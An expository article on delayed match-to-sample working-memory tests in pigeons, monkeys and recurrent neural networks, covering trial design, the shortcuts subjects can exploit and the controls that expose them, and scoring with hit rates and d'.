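# Delayed match-to-sample: a working-memory test for animals and neural networks, and its use as a held-out task

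## What a delayed match-to-sample trial asks for

Delayed match-to-sample (DMS) is a laboratory test of short-term memory. The subject sees a stimulus, waits after it disappears, and must then respond based on what matches it. Psychologists have tested pigeons, crows, monkeys, children and adults this way, and neuroscientists have tested simulated neural networks. Some of those networks were trained only on other tasks, so DMS measures how well they perform on a task they have never practised.

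In a typical trial, a hungry pigeon faces a row of three keys, small discs that can light up and register a peck. The middle key turns red, the pigeon pecks it, and the light goes out. After five seconds of darkness, the two outer keys light up together, one red and one green. The pigeon gets grain if it pecks red, but only a pause before the next trial if it pecks green. If the middle key turns green on the next trial, the pigeon must peck green to get grain. The red light at the start is the sample, the dark interval is the delay, and the two lights at the end are the comparison stimuli. In another common variant, a single light, the test stimulus, follows the delay, and the subject responds "same" or "different".

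Real experiments differ from this mainly in bookkeeping. In *Plasticity in D1-Like Receptor Expression Is Associated with Different Components of Cognitive Processes*, the sample stayed on until the pigeon had pecked it 15 times, which makes it hard for a bird to miss the colour. A correct choice earned three seconds of food, a wrong one cost ten seconds in the dark, and a session ran to 80 trials. The order of trials matters more than any of these numbers. The pigeon study *Aniracetam does not improve working memory in neurologically healthy pigeons* used four arrangements of the keys, 16 times each in a session of 64 trials:

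| Left key | Sample (middle key) | Right key | Correct peck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red | red | green | left |
| green | red | red | right |
| red | green | green | right |
| green | green | red | left |

To choose correctly on every trial, a bird must use both its memory of the sample and the colors of the outer keys. A bird that always pecks left is correct in two of the four rows, and so is a bird that always pecks red. Both score 50%, which is chance. A bird that remembers the sample perfectly but ignores the outer keys does no better, because after a red sample the correct key is on the left as often as on the right. A bird that looks at the outer keys but has forgotten the sample also does no better than chance.

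To answer correctly, the subject has to remember the sample through the delay, compare it with what it now sees, and know the rule, because nothing in the lights indicates that the matching colour is rewarded. An experimenter can reverse the rule and reward the colour that differs, which turns the task into delayed non-match-to-sample (DNMS). The burden on memory stays the same, but subjects may learn the two rules at different speeds. Murray (2024) recalls in *Quality Controls*, a memoir of primate memory research, that monkeys in the 1970s learned the non-matching rule faster than the matching one, at least as experimenters then ran the test.

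Comparison is the hardest of the three to verify. With only two colours, a pigeon could score perfectly by learning two separate habits, "after red, peck red" and "after green, peck green", without any grasp of sameness. Another shortcut is possible when the stimuli are not the same few every day. Funahashi (2017) points out in *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* that the sample reappears at the end of the trial, so the subject can choose it because it looks familiar, without remembering that it was the sample.

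### Working memory and reference memory

Animal researchers call the two kinds of knowledge used in this trial working memory and reference memory. Working memory is information that the subject needs only for the current trial, such as the fact that the sample was red. Reference memory is knowledge that holds across trials, such as that choosing the matching colour is rewarded, that pecking a lit key has an effect, and that grain appears in the tray. Roberts (2018), in *Reference Memory*, traces the term "reference memory" to the psychologist Werner Honig, who introduced it in 1978 for long-term memory of associations, usually formed through many repetitions with the same stimuli. Paule, Bushnell and colleagues (1998), in *Symposium Overview*, quote Honig's distinguishing feature of a working-memory task, which is that "different stimuli govern the criterion response on different trials".

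Working memory and reference memory differ in how long the information stays useful. In DMS, working memory covers the sample, which matters for only one trial. A pigeon that carried "red" over into the next trial would often go wrong. Reference memory covers the rule, which applies to every trial, so a pigeon that forgot it overnight would have to learn it again in the morning. The bird needs both at the comparison, when it uses the rule and the remembered colour to choose between the lights.

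Some researchers define working memory more narrowly. Hahn and Rose (2020), in *Working Memory as an Indicator for Comparative Cognition*, reserve the term for actively keeping information in a state that the animal can manipulate, and they look for sustained activity in nerve cells as evidence of it. *Crows protect visual working memory against interference* makes a similar distinction. It argues that a passive trace, which fades and is easily overwritten, is usually enough to explain success after a short delay, so success alone does not demonstrate active memory. That seems right. An ordinary DMS score is evidence of working memory in the broad sense, meaning that the subject held information for one trial, but it does not show how the subject held it.

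### From the pigeon box to the model network

Researchers used matching tasks before they added a delay. *Studies of chimpanzee vision by Ladygin-Kohts* (Yerkes and Petrunkevitch, 1925) describes how Kohts had a chimpanzee pick out colours and shapes to match samples. By the end of the 1940s, behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour through stimuli, responses and rewards without referring to mental events, had trained pigeons to match red and green keys. They found that a bird would not reliably look at the sample unless it had to peck it first, and many procedures still require that peck.

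Blough added the delay in *Delayed Matching in the Pigeon* (1959), switching the sample off and making four pigeons wait before they could choose. The samples were a flickering white light and a steady one. Blough avoided colours because a coloured light can leave an after-image, which would let a bird match the sample without remembering it. The sample lasted one second, and the delay varied at random within a session, from zero up to ten seconds for some birds.

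Two of the pigeons matched less accurately as the delay grew, as one would expect if memory fades. Their accuracy fell steadily from about 90–95% with no delay to 60–70% at five seconds. The other two behaved more strangely. One of them, Bird 5, was soon matching correctly more than 90% of the time at every delay, including ten seconds, and Blough saw that it did this by behaving differently after each sample. After a flickering sample, the bird backed away from the keys and slowly waved its head until they lit up. After a steady sample, it pecked at the top of the sample window during the delay. Sometimes it lapsed from head-waving into pecking during a long delay, and then it almost always chose the steady key, which was wrong. Later, when Blough opened the box to photograph the bird, its matching at long delays got much worse. It stayed poor for weeks of sessions in which the bird did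 the same thing after either sample, and improved once the bird again had two distinct routines.

Bird 5 had learned, without being trained to, to use its own behaviour as a cue to the sample. Blough's tentative explanation was that food happened to follow some accidental habits and strengthened them, until the habits differed between the two samples and that difference brought more food. The bird with the best score in the experiment may therefore have needed very little memory in the usual sense. Paule and colleagues note that DMS prevents the simplest form of this strategy, in which an animal stands next to a correct position that was fixed before the delay, because the correct key in DMS is unknown until the delay ends. But they take Blough's pigeons as proof that no procedure of this kind is immune to such strategies.

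The procedure spread quickly. Berryman, Cumming and Nevin (1963), in *Acquisition of Delayed Matching in the Pigeon*, took pigeons through three matching procedures in succession with red, green and blue light. Tasks with a delay also appealed to neurophysiologists, who record from living nerve cells, because any activity that differs between red and green trials while both lights are off could be the memory itself. Funahashi dates the early recordings to 1971, when Fuster and Alexander had monkeys remember which of two wells held food and found cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that fired above their resting rate throughout the delay. In DMS, monkeys have to remember colours, shapes and objects in the same way. Modellers then tried to build networks that reproduced the monkeys' behaviour and the activity of their nerve cells.

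### What a recurrent network is

Most of these models are recurrent networks. A recurrent network consists of units, each with an activity, a single number that stands loosely for how fast a nerve cell is firing. Connections run between the units, and each connection has a strength, its weight. Time moves in steps, and at every step each unit adds up what reaches it and takes on a new activity:

r(t+1) = f(W r(t) + U u(t))

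Here r(t) is the list of all the units' activities at step t, and r(t+1) is the list one step later. The input at step t is u(t), which might contain one number that is 1 while a red light is on and 0 otherwise, and another that does the same for green. W is the table of weights among the units, and its entry in row i and column j is how strongly unit j drives unit i. U is the table of weights from the inputs to the units. The function f turns each unit's total drive into that unit's activity, often by keeping it between a minimum and a maximum.

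The term W r(t) makes the network recurrent. Without it, the equation would be r(t+1) = f(U u(t)). Both lights are off during the delay, so u(t) is zero and every unit would take the value f(0) whatever the sample was. The network would then have no trace of the sample when the comparison appears.

Two units are enough to show how feedback changes this. Red light drives one unit and green light drives the other, each with an input weight of 1. Each unit also excites itself with a weight of 1 and has no effect on the other. The function f returns 1 if the total drive is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. When the red light comes on, the red unit receives a drive of 1 and its activity becomes 1. When the light goes out, the unit still sends itself 1 × 1 = 1, which is above 0.5, so it stays on at every later step. The green unit stays at 0. If the self-excitation weight were 0.4 instead, the red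 unit's drive would be only 0.4 one step after the light went out, so the unit would switch off and the network would no longer store the sample.

*Correlations in background activity control persistent state stability and allow execution of working memory tasks* uses a fuller version of this arrangement, in which each of the two units is a population of simulated nerve cells that excite one another. Activity in one population encodes red, activity in the other encodes blue, and when both are silent the network holds no colour.

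The two-unit network can also compare the test light with the one it remembers. Suppose the sample was red and a single test light follows the delay. If the test light is red, the red unit is already on and total activity stays at 1. If it is green, the green unit turns on too and total activity rises to 2. A readout that responds "same" at 1 and "different" at 2 solves the task. *Modeling behavior in different delay match to sample tasks in one simple network* (Amit, Yakovlev and Hochstein, 2013) proposes a similar readout for a larger network. The readout detects a match by the smaller rise in overall activity when the pattern is already in memory. The model also uses random activity to clear its memory between trials. The two-unit network would need a reset too, because otherwise both units would stay on permanently after a non-matching trial.

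The network stores the sample and the matching rule in different places. The activity r(t) encodes that the sample was red, and this information appears within a step and disappears when the units are reset. The readout's weights encode that a total of 1 means "same", which is true before the trial starts and after it ends. Swapping the readout's two responses makes the network perform DNMS without changing how it holds the sample.

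In a network whose weights stay fixed during the trial, working memory can fairly be equated with activity and reference memory with weights, but the definitions don't require this. Some networks have plastic weights, which the network's own learning rule keeps changing during the task, and these can store the sample. A rule can also be present as activity, if an outside signal indicates on every trial which task to perform.

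### Training, testing and holding out

During training, a learning procedure changes the network's weights, usually in response to errors or rewards, until the network performs well enough. During testing, the experimenter measures its performance. The weights are usually fixed by then, but a network with plastic weights may keep learning during the test, in which case its score partly reflects what it learned there.

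Holding something out means keeping it out of training so that it can serve as a test. If an experimenter trains a network to match red and green and then tests it on blue, only the stimulus is new. Holding out the whole task is more demanding, because the experimenter doesn't use DMS at all in building or training the system. The system has therefore had no feedback on DMS trials before its first one.

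Pigeon experiments train the birds on DMS itself. In *Plasticity in D1-Like Receptor Expression*, the birds trained with no delay until they chose correctly 80% of the time in at least three sessions in a row, and only then with a one-second delay. The experimenter wants a bird that knows the rule, so that its later errors can be traced to something else.

What a result can reveal comes down to three questions, and a single percentage correct rarely answers more than one of them.

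Researchers judge whether a subject can remember by how its accuracy changes with the delay. Murray describes monkeys with surgical damage deep in the temporal lobe that did well on DNMS when the delay was ten seconds, so they evidently knew the rule, wanted the food and could tell the objects apart. Their scores dropped sharply at longer delays, which pointed to a memory problem.

Paule and colleagues recommend trials on which the sample stays in view beside the comparison stimuli, to test whether the subject can compare them without having to remember the sample. A subject that fails these trials has a problem with perceiving the stimuli or with the rule, and a longer delay will not help to diagnose it. If the sample disappears just as the comparison stimuli appear, the subject must also have taken in the sample, a step Paule and colleagues call encoding.

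To test whether a subject can acquire the rule, the experimenter needs a record of learning that begins before the subject had the rule, and an account of what it already knew. A high score from a trained expert is almost no help. The pigeons in *Neural Correlates of Executive Control in the Avian Brain* could already match with the sample in view, but they still needed 1,987 trials on average to reach 90% correct at delays of zero and then half a second. The slowest bird took 3,264. A network that performs well on DMS after training on it acquired the rule in training, but the test score doesn't show how easily. If DMS was held out and the network still performs well, it must have acquired the rule from an instruction, from related tasks, or from learning during the test itself.

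## Choosing the stimuli, the delay and the response

A subject can score well on DMS by using a strategy the experimenter didn't intend, as Blough's head-waving pigeon did. The experimenter allows or prevents most of these strategies before the first trial, by choosing how the subject responds, what counts as a match, where the stimuli come from and what happens during the delay.

### The response

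When the subject chooses among comparison stimuli, chance accuracy is easy to calculate. It is 50% with the pigeon's two keys and 25% with four options. The drawback is that the subject sees the options together, so it only has to decide which one seems most like something it saw recently, and a faint memory of the sample may be enough for that.

A same/different report removes the second comparison stimulus. In the trial shown in the Psychonomic Society's *Simian memory has no time for decay*, a monkey sees a photograph, waits, and then sees a photograph beside a white rectangle. It touches the photograph if it is the same one and the rectangle if it is not. The monkey has to decide how familiar the photograph must seem before it responds "same", and a monkey that leans towards "same" will make most of its errors on non-matching trials.

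The position of the response options also matters, because if "same" is always on the left, the subject can start preparing a movement as soon as it sees the test stimulus. *Anterior-posterior gradient of plasticity in primate prefrontal cortex* describes monkeys that looked at a green square for a match or a blue one for a non-match, with the positions of the two squares varying at random. The monkeys could decide early whether the stimuli matched, but they could not plan the eye movement until the squares appeared.

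The order of trials can also reveal the answer. The monkeys in *Prefrontal cortical plasticity during learning of cognitive tasks* began with matching trials on some days and non-matching trials on others. A monkey could try both targets, find out which one was rewarded that day and keep choosing it without comparing the stimuli. A high score from blocked trials is therefore no evidence of matching, and a run of errors just after each change of block would reveal this strategy. The trainers later alternated shorter and shorter blocks until the two kinds of trial were randomly mixed.

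Modellers often use a third format, go/no-go, in which the subject responds to one kind of trial and does nothing on the other. In the DMS task of *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the network should respond in the direction of the second stimulus if the two match and otherwise keep "fixating" (give no response). A network that never responds is therefore correct on every non-matching trial. In the sparser version used in *A ghost mechanism* (2025), each of the two cues is +1 or −1, and the output should be 1 in a final response interval if the cues were the same, and 0 at all other times. A network whose output is stuck at 0 is right throughout every non-matching trial and for most of every matching one, so its time-averaged error can be small even though it has learned nothing. Reporting accuracy on matching trials separately would reveal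 this failure.

Go/no-go can also make one sample require less memory than the other. In *Persistent neural activity in auditory cortex is related to auditory working memory*, monkeys heard two tones and released a bar only after the sequence AA, not after AB, BA or BB. If the first tone was B, the monkey could stop remembering it, because releasing the bar would be wrong whatever came second. The experimenters wanted this difference so that they could compare high and low memory loads using the same sounds, and they ran a second task with the roles of A and B exchanged. The difference would be a fault in a test meant to measure memory for both samples, which has to count both AA and BB as matches.

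### The rule

Under an identity rule, the correct comparison is the same stimulus as the sample. Under an arbitrary or symbolic rule, the experimenter decides which comparison is correct for each sample. Zentall (2021), in *Pigeons Have Much Cognitive Behavior in Common With Humans*, describes birds that learned to choose a circle after either a red light or a vertical line, and a dot after either a green light or a horizontal line. A bird needs only a memory of the sample and the four learned pairings, so an animal with no notion of sameness could score 100%. Symbolic matching is therefore a reasonable test of memory, but it doesn't test whether an animal can tell that two stimuli are the same.

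Animals trained on identity matching with a few stimuli might learn only separate pairings, such as "after red, peck red", without learning the concept of sameness. The obvious check is to introduce new stimuli. Zentall reports that pigeons trained with shapes benefited somewhat when they moved on to colours. But pigeons avoid unfamiliar stimuli, so their accuracy drops at first whether or not they have the concept, and the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

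One experiment that Zentall recounts avoids this problem by using only familiar colours. Pigeons learned either matching or non-matching with four colours. Each sample always appeared with the same non-matching colour, which was the wrong choice for the matching birds and the right one for the non-matching birds. On test trials, the experimenters replaced one of the two comparison colours with a colour that the bird knew but had never seen with that sample. If the birds had learned which colour to peck after each sample, replacing the correct colour should have lowered both groups' accuracy. It did so for the matching birds but barely affected the non-matching birds, whose accuracy fell sharply when the experimenters replaced the *incorrect* colour, the one that matched the sample. Apparently they had been finding the match and avoiding it. Zentall takes this as evidence that sameness matters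 to pigeons. Four separate habits of the form "after red, avoid red" would produce the same result, though it would then be odd that the birds learned those rather than habits like "after red, peck blue", which would have worked equally well.

In *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization*, baboons had to match on colour or on shape, depending on a cue. On colour trials with a familiar sample, they averaged 61% correct when the distractor was also familiar and 28% when it contained a new colour or shape. On shape trials the figures were 56% and 32%. An animal that compared each option with the sample should have easily rejected a new colour. The baboons seem to have memorised an answer for each combination and otherwise chosen whatever was new.

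Under a category rule, as in delayed match-to-category (DMC), two stimuli match if they belong to the same learned category, even if they look different. A subject may then fail because it remembers poorly or because it doesn't know the categories well. If members of a category look alike, a subject may also succeed just by comparing their appearance. The experimenter can check for this with matching pairs that look very different and non-matching pairs that look similar but fall on opposite sides of the category boundary.

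A non-match rule has its own shortcut, which is to choose whatever is new. In *The Effects of a Novel Non-catechol Dopamine Partial Agonist on Working Memory*, a monkey pushes a sample object aside to get food, and ten seconds later has to choose between that object and a new one, with the food under the new one. The object that differs from the sample is always the one the monkey has never seen, so a monkey that likes novelty starts with an advantage.

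Sequences can turn a non-match task into change detection. In *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, monkeys saw a sample, then the same image one to four more times at intervals of 1.5 seconds, and had to press a button when a different image appeared. They could do this by comparing each image with the one just before it, so they only had to remember an image for 1.5 seconds, however long the trial lasted. With no gap between images, the subject doesn't need memory at all, because it can watch for a flicker on the screen. *Contributions of Lateral and Orbital Frontal Regions to Abstract Rule Acquisition* used a matching task meant to have almost no memory load, but still included a blank of 100 milliseconds to stop subjects from relying on the flicker.

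### The stimuli

The number of different stimuli looks like a practical detail, but it can decide which kind of memory the test measures.

If each trial uses photographs the monkey has never seen, the monkey can choose correctly by picking the one that looks familiar. Seeing the sample makes it a little familiar, while the other photograph at the test is still new. The monkey does not have to know that the familiar photograph was the sample or when it appeared, and it does not have to do anything during the delay. A pool of a thousand or more images works nearly as well as using new images on every trial, because an image's familiarity has largely worn off by the time it is used again.

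Suppose every trial uses the same two images, A and B. Both appear at every test, so any difference in their familiarity comes from their turns as sample. As an invented example, if each turn as sample adds 1 unit of familiarity and a fifth of an image's familiarity fades by the next trial, the monkey can be misled when image A was the sample on the last two trials and B is the sample now. B has 1 unit from this trial. A has 0.8 left from the last trial and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from the one before, for a total of 1.44, so a monkey that picks the more familiar image wrongly picks A.

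Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which earlier material disrupts memory for later material. In retroactive interference, something that comes after the sample disrupts memory for it. Proactive interference typically shows up as errors that repeat something from the previous trial. In *It's hard to forget*, two monkeys worked with 16 familiar images and had to respond when one of several samples reappeared. They wrongly responded to 9% of the images that had appeared on the previous trial, and less often to images from earlier trials. Martin-Ordas, Atencia and Fernandez-Navarro (2020), in *Forgetting in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found something similar when chimpanzees had to remember which of three containers hid food. When the chimpanzees made mistakes, they tended to choose the container that had held the food on the previous trial. With waits of 30 seconds, these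 errors were more common than errors towards food that the chimpanzees had watched someone hide during the wait.

When an experiment records only the animal's choices, the experimenter has to infer what the animal held in memory from its pattern of errors. Recordings from nerve cells can give more direct evidence. Hahn and Rose point out that on some error trials, the cells that normally stay active after sample B stay active after sample A, and the animal then chooses B. On those trials, the animal was holding the wrong sample in memory rather than no sample at all.

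In a simulated network, earlier trials can interfere with later ones only if the weights change across trials or activity carries over from one trial to the next. Fixing the weights and starting every trial from the same activity state prevents this interference.

Basile (2013), in *Recollection and familiarity in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, reports an experiment with Robert Hampton that separated the two kinds of memory. Six monkeys did DMS with a set of just four images, which they knew very well, and with a set of 1,400 that they had rarely seen. Large sets are much easier, so to start from similar scores the experimenters used a delay of one second for the small set and 30 seconds for the large one. On half the trials the delay was empty. On the others, the monkey had to do one of three things before the test would appear:

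- touch a blue square in a corner of the screen;
- touch a photograph in a corner of the screen;
- look at a photograph and classify it as a bird, fish, flower or person by touching the right symbol in a corner.

All three tasks ended in the same movement but required different amounts of thought. If the monkeys were actively keeping the sample in mind, classifying should have lowered accuracy the most. It did with the small set, where touching the square lowered accuracy and classifying lowered it much further. The photograph task's effect fell in between, though its difference from the square's was not statistically reliable. With the large set, none of the tasks detectably affected accuracy.

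There were other possible explanations, and the follow-up experiments dealt with them well. Classifying stretched the one-second delay to about 2.5 seconds, but an empty delay of four seconds still left the monkeys 79% correct, significantly better than they had done after the classification. With the large set, it made no difference whether the monkeys classified at the start of the 30 seconds or at the end (64% and 65%). Finally, the experimenters used images that the monkeys could not classify, and set the delay to four seconds for both sets:

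| Images to remember | Empty delay | Classification during the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 familiar images | 86% | 51% |
| 400 relatively unfamiliar images | 95% | 90% |

The five-point drop in the bottom row might be real but too small to detect with only six monkeys. The important result is that it is much smaller than the 35-point drop. Basile is careful about naming what the monkeys used with the large set, because the experiment cannot distinguish between familiarity, a judgement of how recently an image appeared, and a judgement of novelty. Whichever they used, a high score with trial-unique images does not show that the subject kept the sample actively in mind.

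With a small set of stimuli, a low score may reflect confusion with earlier trials rather than rapid forgetting, and the subject can easily learn separate habits rather than a general rule. It probably takes two tests to find out both whether the subject holds the sample, which calls for a small set, and whether it has a general rule, which calls for new stimuli.

The experimenter also has to decide how the options differ from one another. In an early training stage of *Dimension of visual information interacts with working memory in monkeys and humans*, the wrong options differed from the sample in both colour and shape, so a monkey that remembered only the colour could get every trial right. In the final version, each wrong option shared either its colour or its shape with the sample. If accuracy collapses when the wrong options start to share a feature with the sample, this indicates that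 the subject had stored only that feature.

### The delay

If the delay always lasts five seconds, an animal can learn when to expect the test, and a network can learn a pattern of activity that is readable only at the trained moment. Varying the delay at random makes the subject hold the sample in a form it can use at any time. *Neuronal population coding of perceived and memorized visual features* varied the delay from 1.2 to 2 seconds and mixed in trials on which the sample stayed on the screen. The monkeys did better on those trials, and the difference is a fair estimate of how much having to remember the sample lowered their performance. Testing at delays outside the trained range will reveal a memory that works for only one interval.

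Scores can fall with the delay even when the subject has forgotten nothing. Pigeons usually learn to match with no delay at first, so the only darkness they meet during that training is the gap between trials. When the experimenter then inserts a dark delay, a bird may mistake it for that gap and, when the comparison lights come on, act as if the earlier trial were over. It pecks at random, though it may remember the sample perfectly well. If so, the drop should appear as soon as the delay is long enough to notice. The experimenter can fix this by making the two intervals look different, for example by lighting the box in one and leaving it dark in the other. The bird needs some training with the new signal first, because the novelty of the light could itself lower the score. If accuracy then recovers, the bird had been confused about the procedure.

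### Remembering what to do instead of what was there

During the delay, a subject can remember the sample ("it was red"), which psychologists call retrospective coding. It can also work out at the start what it will have to do and remember that instead ("peck the circle"), which is prospective coding. The two are hard to tell apart in identity matching with colours, because the bird saw red and will peck red. Symbolic matching can separate them because the sample and the correct choice differ.

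If the animal knows in advance where the correct answer will be, it can store a movement. Hahn and Rose recommend randomising the position of the correct option, which rules this out. A prospective code can also represent the expected reward. If correct choices earn corn after a red sample and wheat after a green one, pigeons can choose correctly by the food they expect, even when they have forgotten the sample. In the experiment Zentall describes as showing this, pigeons learned two matching tasks, one with colours and one with shapes. In each task, correct choices earned corn after one sample and wheat after the other. The experimenters then combined the samples of one task with the comparisons of the other. The pigeons had never learned these pairings, and only the expected food linked sample to choice, yet they chose correctly more often than chance. Giving the same food for every correct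 choice removes this cue.

Even a retrospective code may not preserve the sample's appearance. Pigeons normally forget the slant of a line faster than a colour. But when a red light and a vertical line both meant "choose the circle", accuracy fell at similar rates for both as the delay grew. Zentall cites further work suggesting that the birds coded both samples as the one that was easier to remember, so after seeing the vertical line they remembered something like "red". If so, the rate at which accuracy fell after the vertical line did not measure how quickly the birds forget lines.

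Animals may also switch codes partway through a trial. In a maze with food at the end of each of, say, twelve arms, a rat should visit every arm once. Rats make the most errors when the experimenter interrupts them midway through their visits, and few when the interruption comes early or late. This pattern is consistent with rats first remembering which arms they have visited and then, once that list gets long, remembering which arms remain. Pigeons show a similar pattern with a panel of keys. So evidence that an animal uses one code at one point in a task does not show which code it uses at another.

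A subject can also carry the answer more crudely, by holding a posture through an empty delay. The experimenter can film the subject during the delay and check whether its behaviour differs between samples, or give it a task that disrupts the posture. In Basile's experiment, the drop after touching the blue square could partly come from disrupting some bodily habit. That disruption can't explain the much larger drop after classification, which required the same kind of touch.

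### Telling a pigeon to forget

In directed forgetting, people who are told they can forget some words on a list later remember those words less well than the others, presumably because they stop rehearsing them. If animals show the same effect, they partly control their memory during the delay, and a stimulus that appears in the delay may change what they do with the sample. Zentall's account of the pigeon work describes a fault in the early design that any experimenter could repeat.

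In the first experiments, pigeons did DMS, and on some trials a signal during the delay meant that no comparison stimuli would follow, so the bird could safely forget the sample. On rare probe trials, the experimenters showed the signal and then tested the bird anyway, and it did badly. But the signal had also meant that there would be no food on that trial. A bird that expected no food might respond poorly for that reason alone, even if it remembered the sample.

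The first fix was to follow the forget signal with an easy task unrelated to the sample, such as choosing between a vertical and a horizontal line, where vertical was always correct. The bird could now earn food with or without the forget signal. On probe trials, the signal no longer reduced its matching accuracy.

The second repair was based on the idea that the birds had no reason to forget the sample, since the easy task put no load on memory. The forget signal now served as the sample for another matching task, so the bird had to remember the signal instead of the first colour. On probe trials, accuracy for the first colour fell significantly. Zentall concludes that pigeons have at least some direct control over what they remember. But the new sample may simply have displaced the old one, as any second item might.

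Brown and Hampton (2020), in *Cognitive control of working memory but not familiarity in rhesus monkeys*, guarded against that reading. After a forget cue, their seven monkeys usually got one of five perceptual tests at random, such as picking the circle of a different size, so they had no particular answer to prepare and hold. The cue stayed on the screen, so they did not have to remember it. On 10% of forget-cue trials, they got a memory test instead. They remembered the sample better after a remember cue than after a forget cue when the image set had four images, but the cue made no difference when it had 1,600.

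This agrees with Basile's result by a different method, which makes both more convincing. However, every monkey did the small set before the large one, so practice could have affected the results. Also, if the monkeys were rehearsing, one would expect the cue to matter more at longer delays, but it did not.

### Distractors and the ABBA sequence

Some experiments put other stimuli between the sample and its match. Miller, Erickson and Desimone (1996), in *Neural Mechanisms of Visual Working Memory in Prefrontal Cortex of the Macaque*, had monkeys hold a metal bar while pictures appeared one at a time, each for half a second with a one-second blank after it. The first picture was the sample. Between zero and four non-matching pictures followed, and then the sample came back, at which point the monkey had 900 milliseconds to let go of the bar. The number of pictures in between varied at random,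 so the monkey could not just count to a fixed position. (It could still be sure of a match at the fifth test picture, because no trial had more than four non-matching ones.)

In what the experimenters called the standard version, a trial might run A, B, C, D, A. Only the sample ever repeats. A monkey can therefore ignore the sample's special role and let go whenever it sees any picture for the second time. The ABBA version exposes this by repeating a distractor. In its shortest form the sequence is sample A, then B, B, A:

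| Picture | Matches the sample? | Already seen on this trial? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (sample) | – | no |
| B | no | no |
| B | no | yes |
| A | yes | yes |

A monkey that responds to any repeated picture will respond at the second B, one picture before A returns, and the trial will end in an error. To respond correctly, it has to know that A was the sample and B was not. It can't pick out A by familiarity either, because by the end of the trial it has seen B more often and more recently.

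*Modeling behavior in different delay match to sample tasks* notes that monkeys trained on the standard version by Miller and Desimone (1994) responded to the repeated B when they first met it, and needed extra training to stop. Their earlier good scores had shown that they could remember pictures well enough to detect a repetition across several others, but not that they were matching each picture to the first one, as the rule requires. The simulated network in the same paper made the same mistake until the modellers strengthened its inhibition, which kept the first picture's activity well above that of later ones.

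Miller and colleagues mixed ABBA trials with standard ones. If every trial contained a repeated distractor, the subject could learn to ignore the first repetition and respond to the second. The experimenter should also score the two kinds of trial separately, because a subject that simply responds to any repetition gets every standard trial right and every ABBA trial wrong. If a tenth of the trials are ABBA, it still scores 90% overall.

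The table lists the shortcuts with the designs that let them in.

| Shortcut | Design that permits it | Control that exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the most familiar stimulus | Trial-unique stimuli or a very large set | A small repeated set |
| Choose whatever is new | Non-match with a brand-new object | Non-match with two equally familiar objects |
| Learn a separate answer for each sample or display | A few stimuli in fixed combinations | New stimuli, or familiar ones in new combinations |
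| Match on one feature | Distractors that differ from the sample in every feature | Distractors that share its colour or shape |
| Respond to any repetition | Sequences in which only the sample repeats | ABBA trials mixed with standard ones |
| Respond to any change | Non-match sequences that keep repeating the sample | A single test stimulus after a long blank delay |
| Never respond | Go/no-go | Separate scores for matching and non-matching trials |
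| Stop remembering once one sample settles the answer | Go only for the pair AA | Make BB a match as well |
| Repeat the answer that was last rewarded | Matching and non-matching trials in blocks | Random order |
| Prepare the movement during the delay | A predictable position for the correct answer | Random positions, revealed only at the test |
| Remember the coming reward | A different food for each sample | The same food for every correct choice |
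| Hold a posture | A long, empty delay | Film of the delay, or a task that interrupts it |

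## Scoring the task, and what animals score

Experimenters usually summarize an animal's several hundred responses as a percentage correct. Suppose a monkey does a same/different version of DMS with 50 matching and 50 non-matching trials, and responds "same" on 45 of the matching trials and 10 of the non-matching ones. Psychologists call the correct "same" responses hits and the wrong ones false alarms, so this monkey has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. It got 45 matching and 40 non-matching trials right, so it scored 85% correct.

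### Hits, false alarms and d'

The 85% mixes the monkey's memory with its readiness to respond "same". Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions based on noisy information, separates the two. It assumes that each test stimulus gives the monkey an impression of familiarity, which varies from trial to trial along a bell curve. Matching stimuli seem more familiar on average, but the curves for matching and non-matching stimuli overlap. The monkey responds "same" whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. The measure d' ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

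d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve) lies. Since z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.20) is about −0.84, the monkey's d' is about 2.12. A monkey that couldn't tell matches from non-matches would have equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d' of zero.

Now suppose the monkey's memory stays the same but it becomes more willing to respond "same". Its hit rate might rise to 98% and its false-alarm rate to 47%. Accuracy falls to about 75%, but d' stays at about 2.1. If a drug shifted the monkey's threshold this way, anyone who saw only the accuracy would conclude that the drug had damaged its memory.

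The formula gives an infinite d' for a perfect score, because z(1) is infinite. Experimenters often count half an error instead of none, which turns 50 hits out of 50 into 49.5, or 99%. The d' of a near-perfect subject therefore depends partly on how many trials it did.

A pigeon choosing between two keys may be biased towards one colour or one side. A bird that is right on 95% of trials with a red sample and 75% of trials with a green one has an accuracy of 85%, but some of its errors come from a preference for red. A common correction averages the logarithms of the ratios of right to wrong choices after each sample (here 19 to 1 and 3 to 1). By this measure, the bird discriminates as well as an unbiased bird that is right about 88% of the time. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, used a logarithmic score to correct for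 such bias when they tested 18 pigeons with red and green circles.

### Same/different designs need another formula

The formula above assumes that the subject has a single impression on each trial, which is stronger when the stimuli match. That is reasonable for trial-unique photographs, where the monkey can judge how familiar the test photograph looks. It is wrong when the sample and the test stimulus both come from a fixed pair, such as two similar shades of grey. Light followed by light is a match, and so is dark followed by dark, so no single scale of lightness separates "same" from "different". The subject has to compare two noisy impressions.

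One way to do this is to take the difference between the two impressions and respond "same" if it is small in either direction. Each impression adds its own noise, so the difference has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of one impression. A hit rate of 90% means the subject accepts differences of up to 1.645 × √2 = 2.33 standard deviations of one impression. On non-matching trials, 20% of the differences fall inside that limit, so the average difference must lie 0.84 × √2 = 1.19 beyond it. The distance between the two shades, d', is therefore 2.33 + 1.19 = 3.52 standard deviations instead of 2.12.

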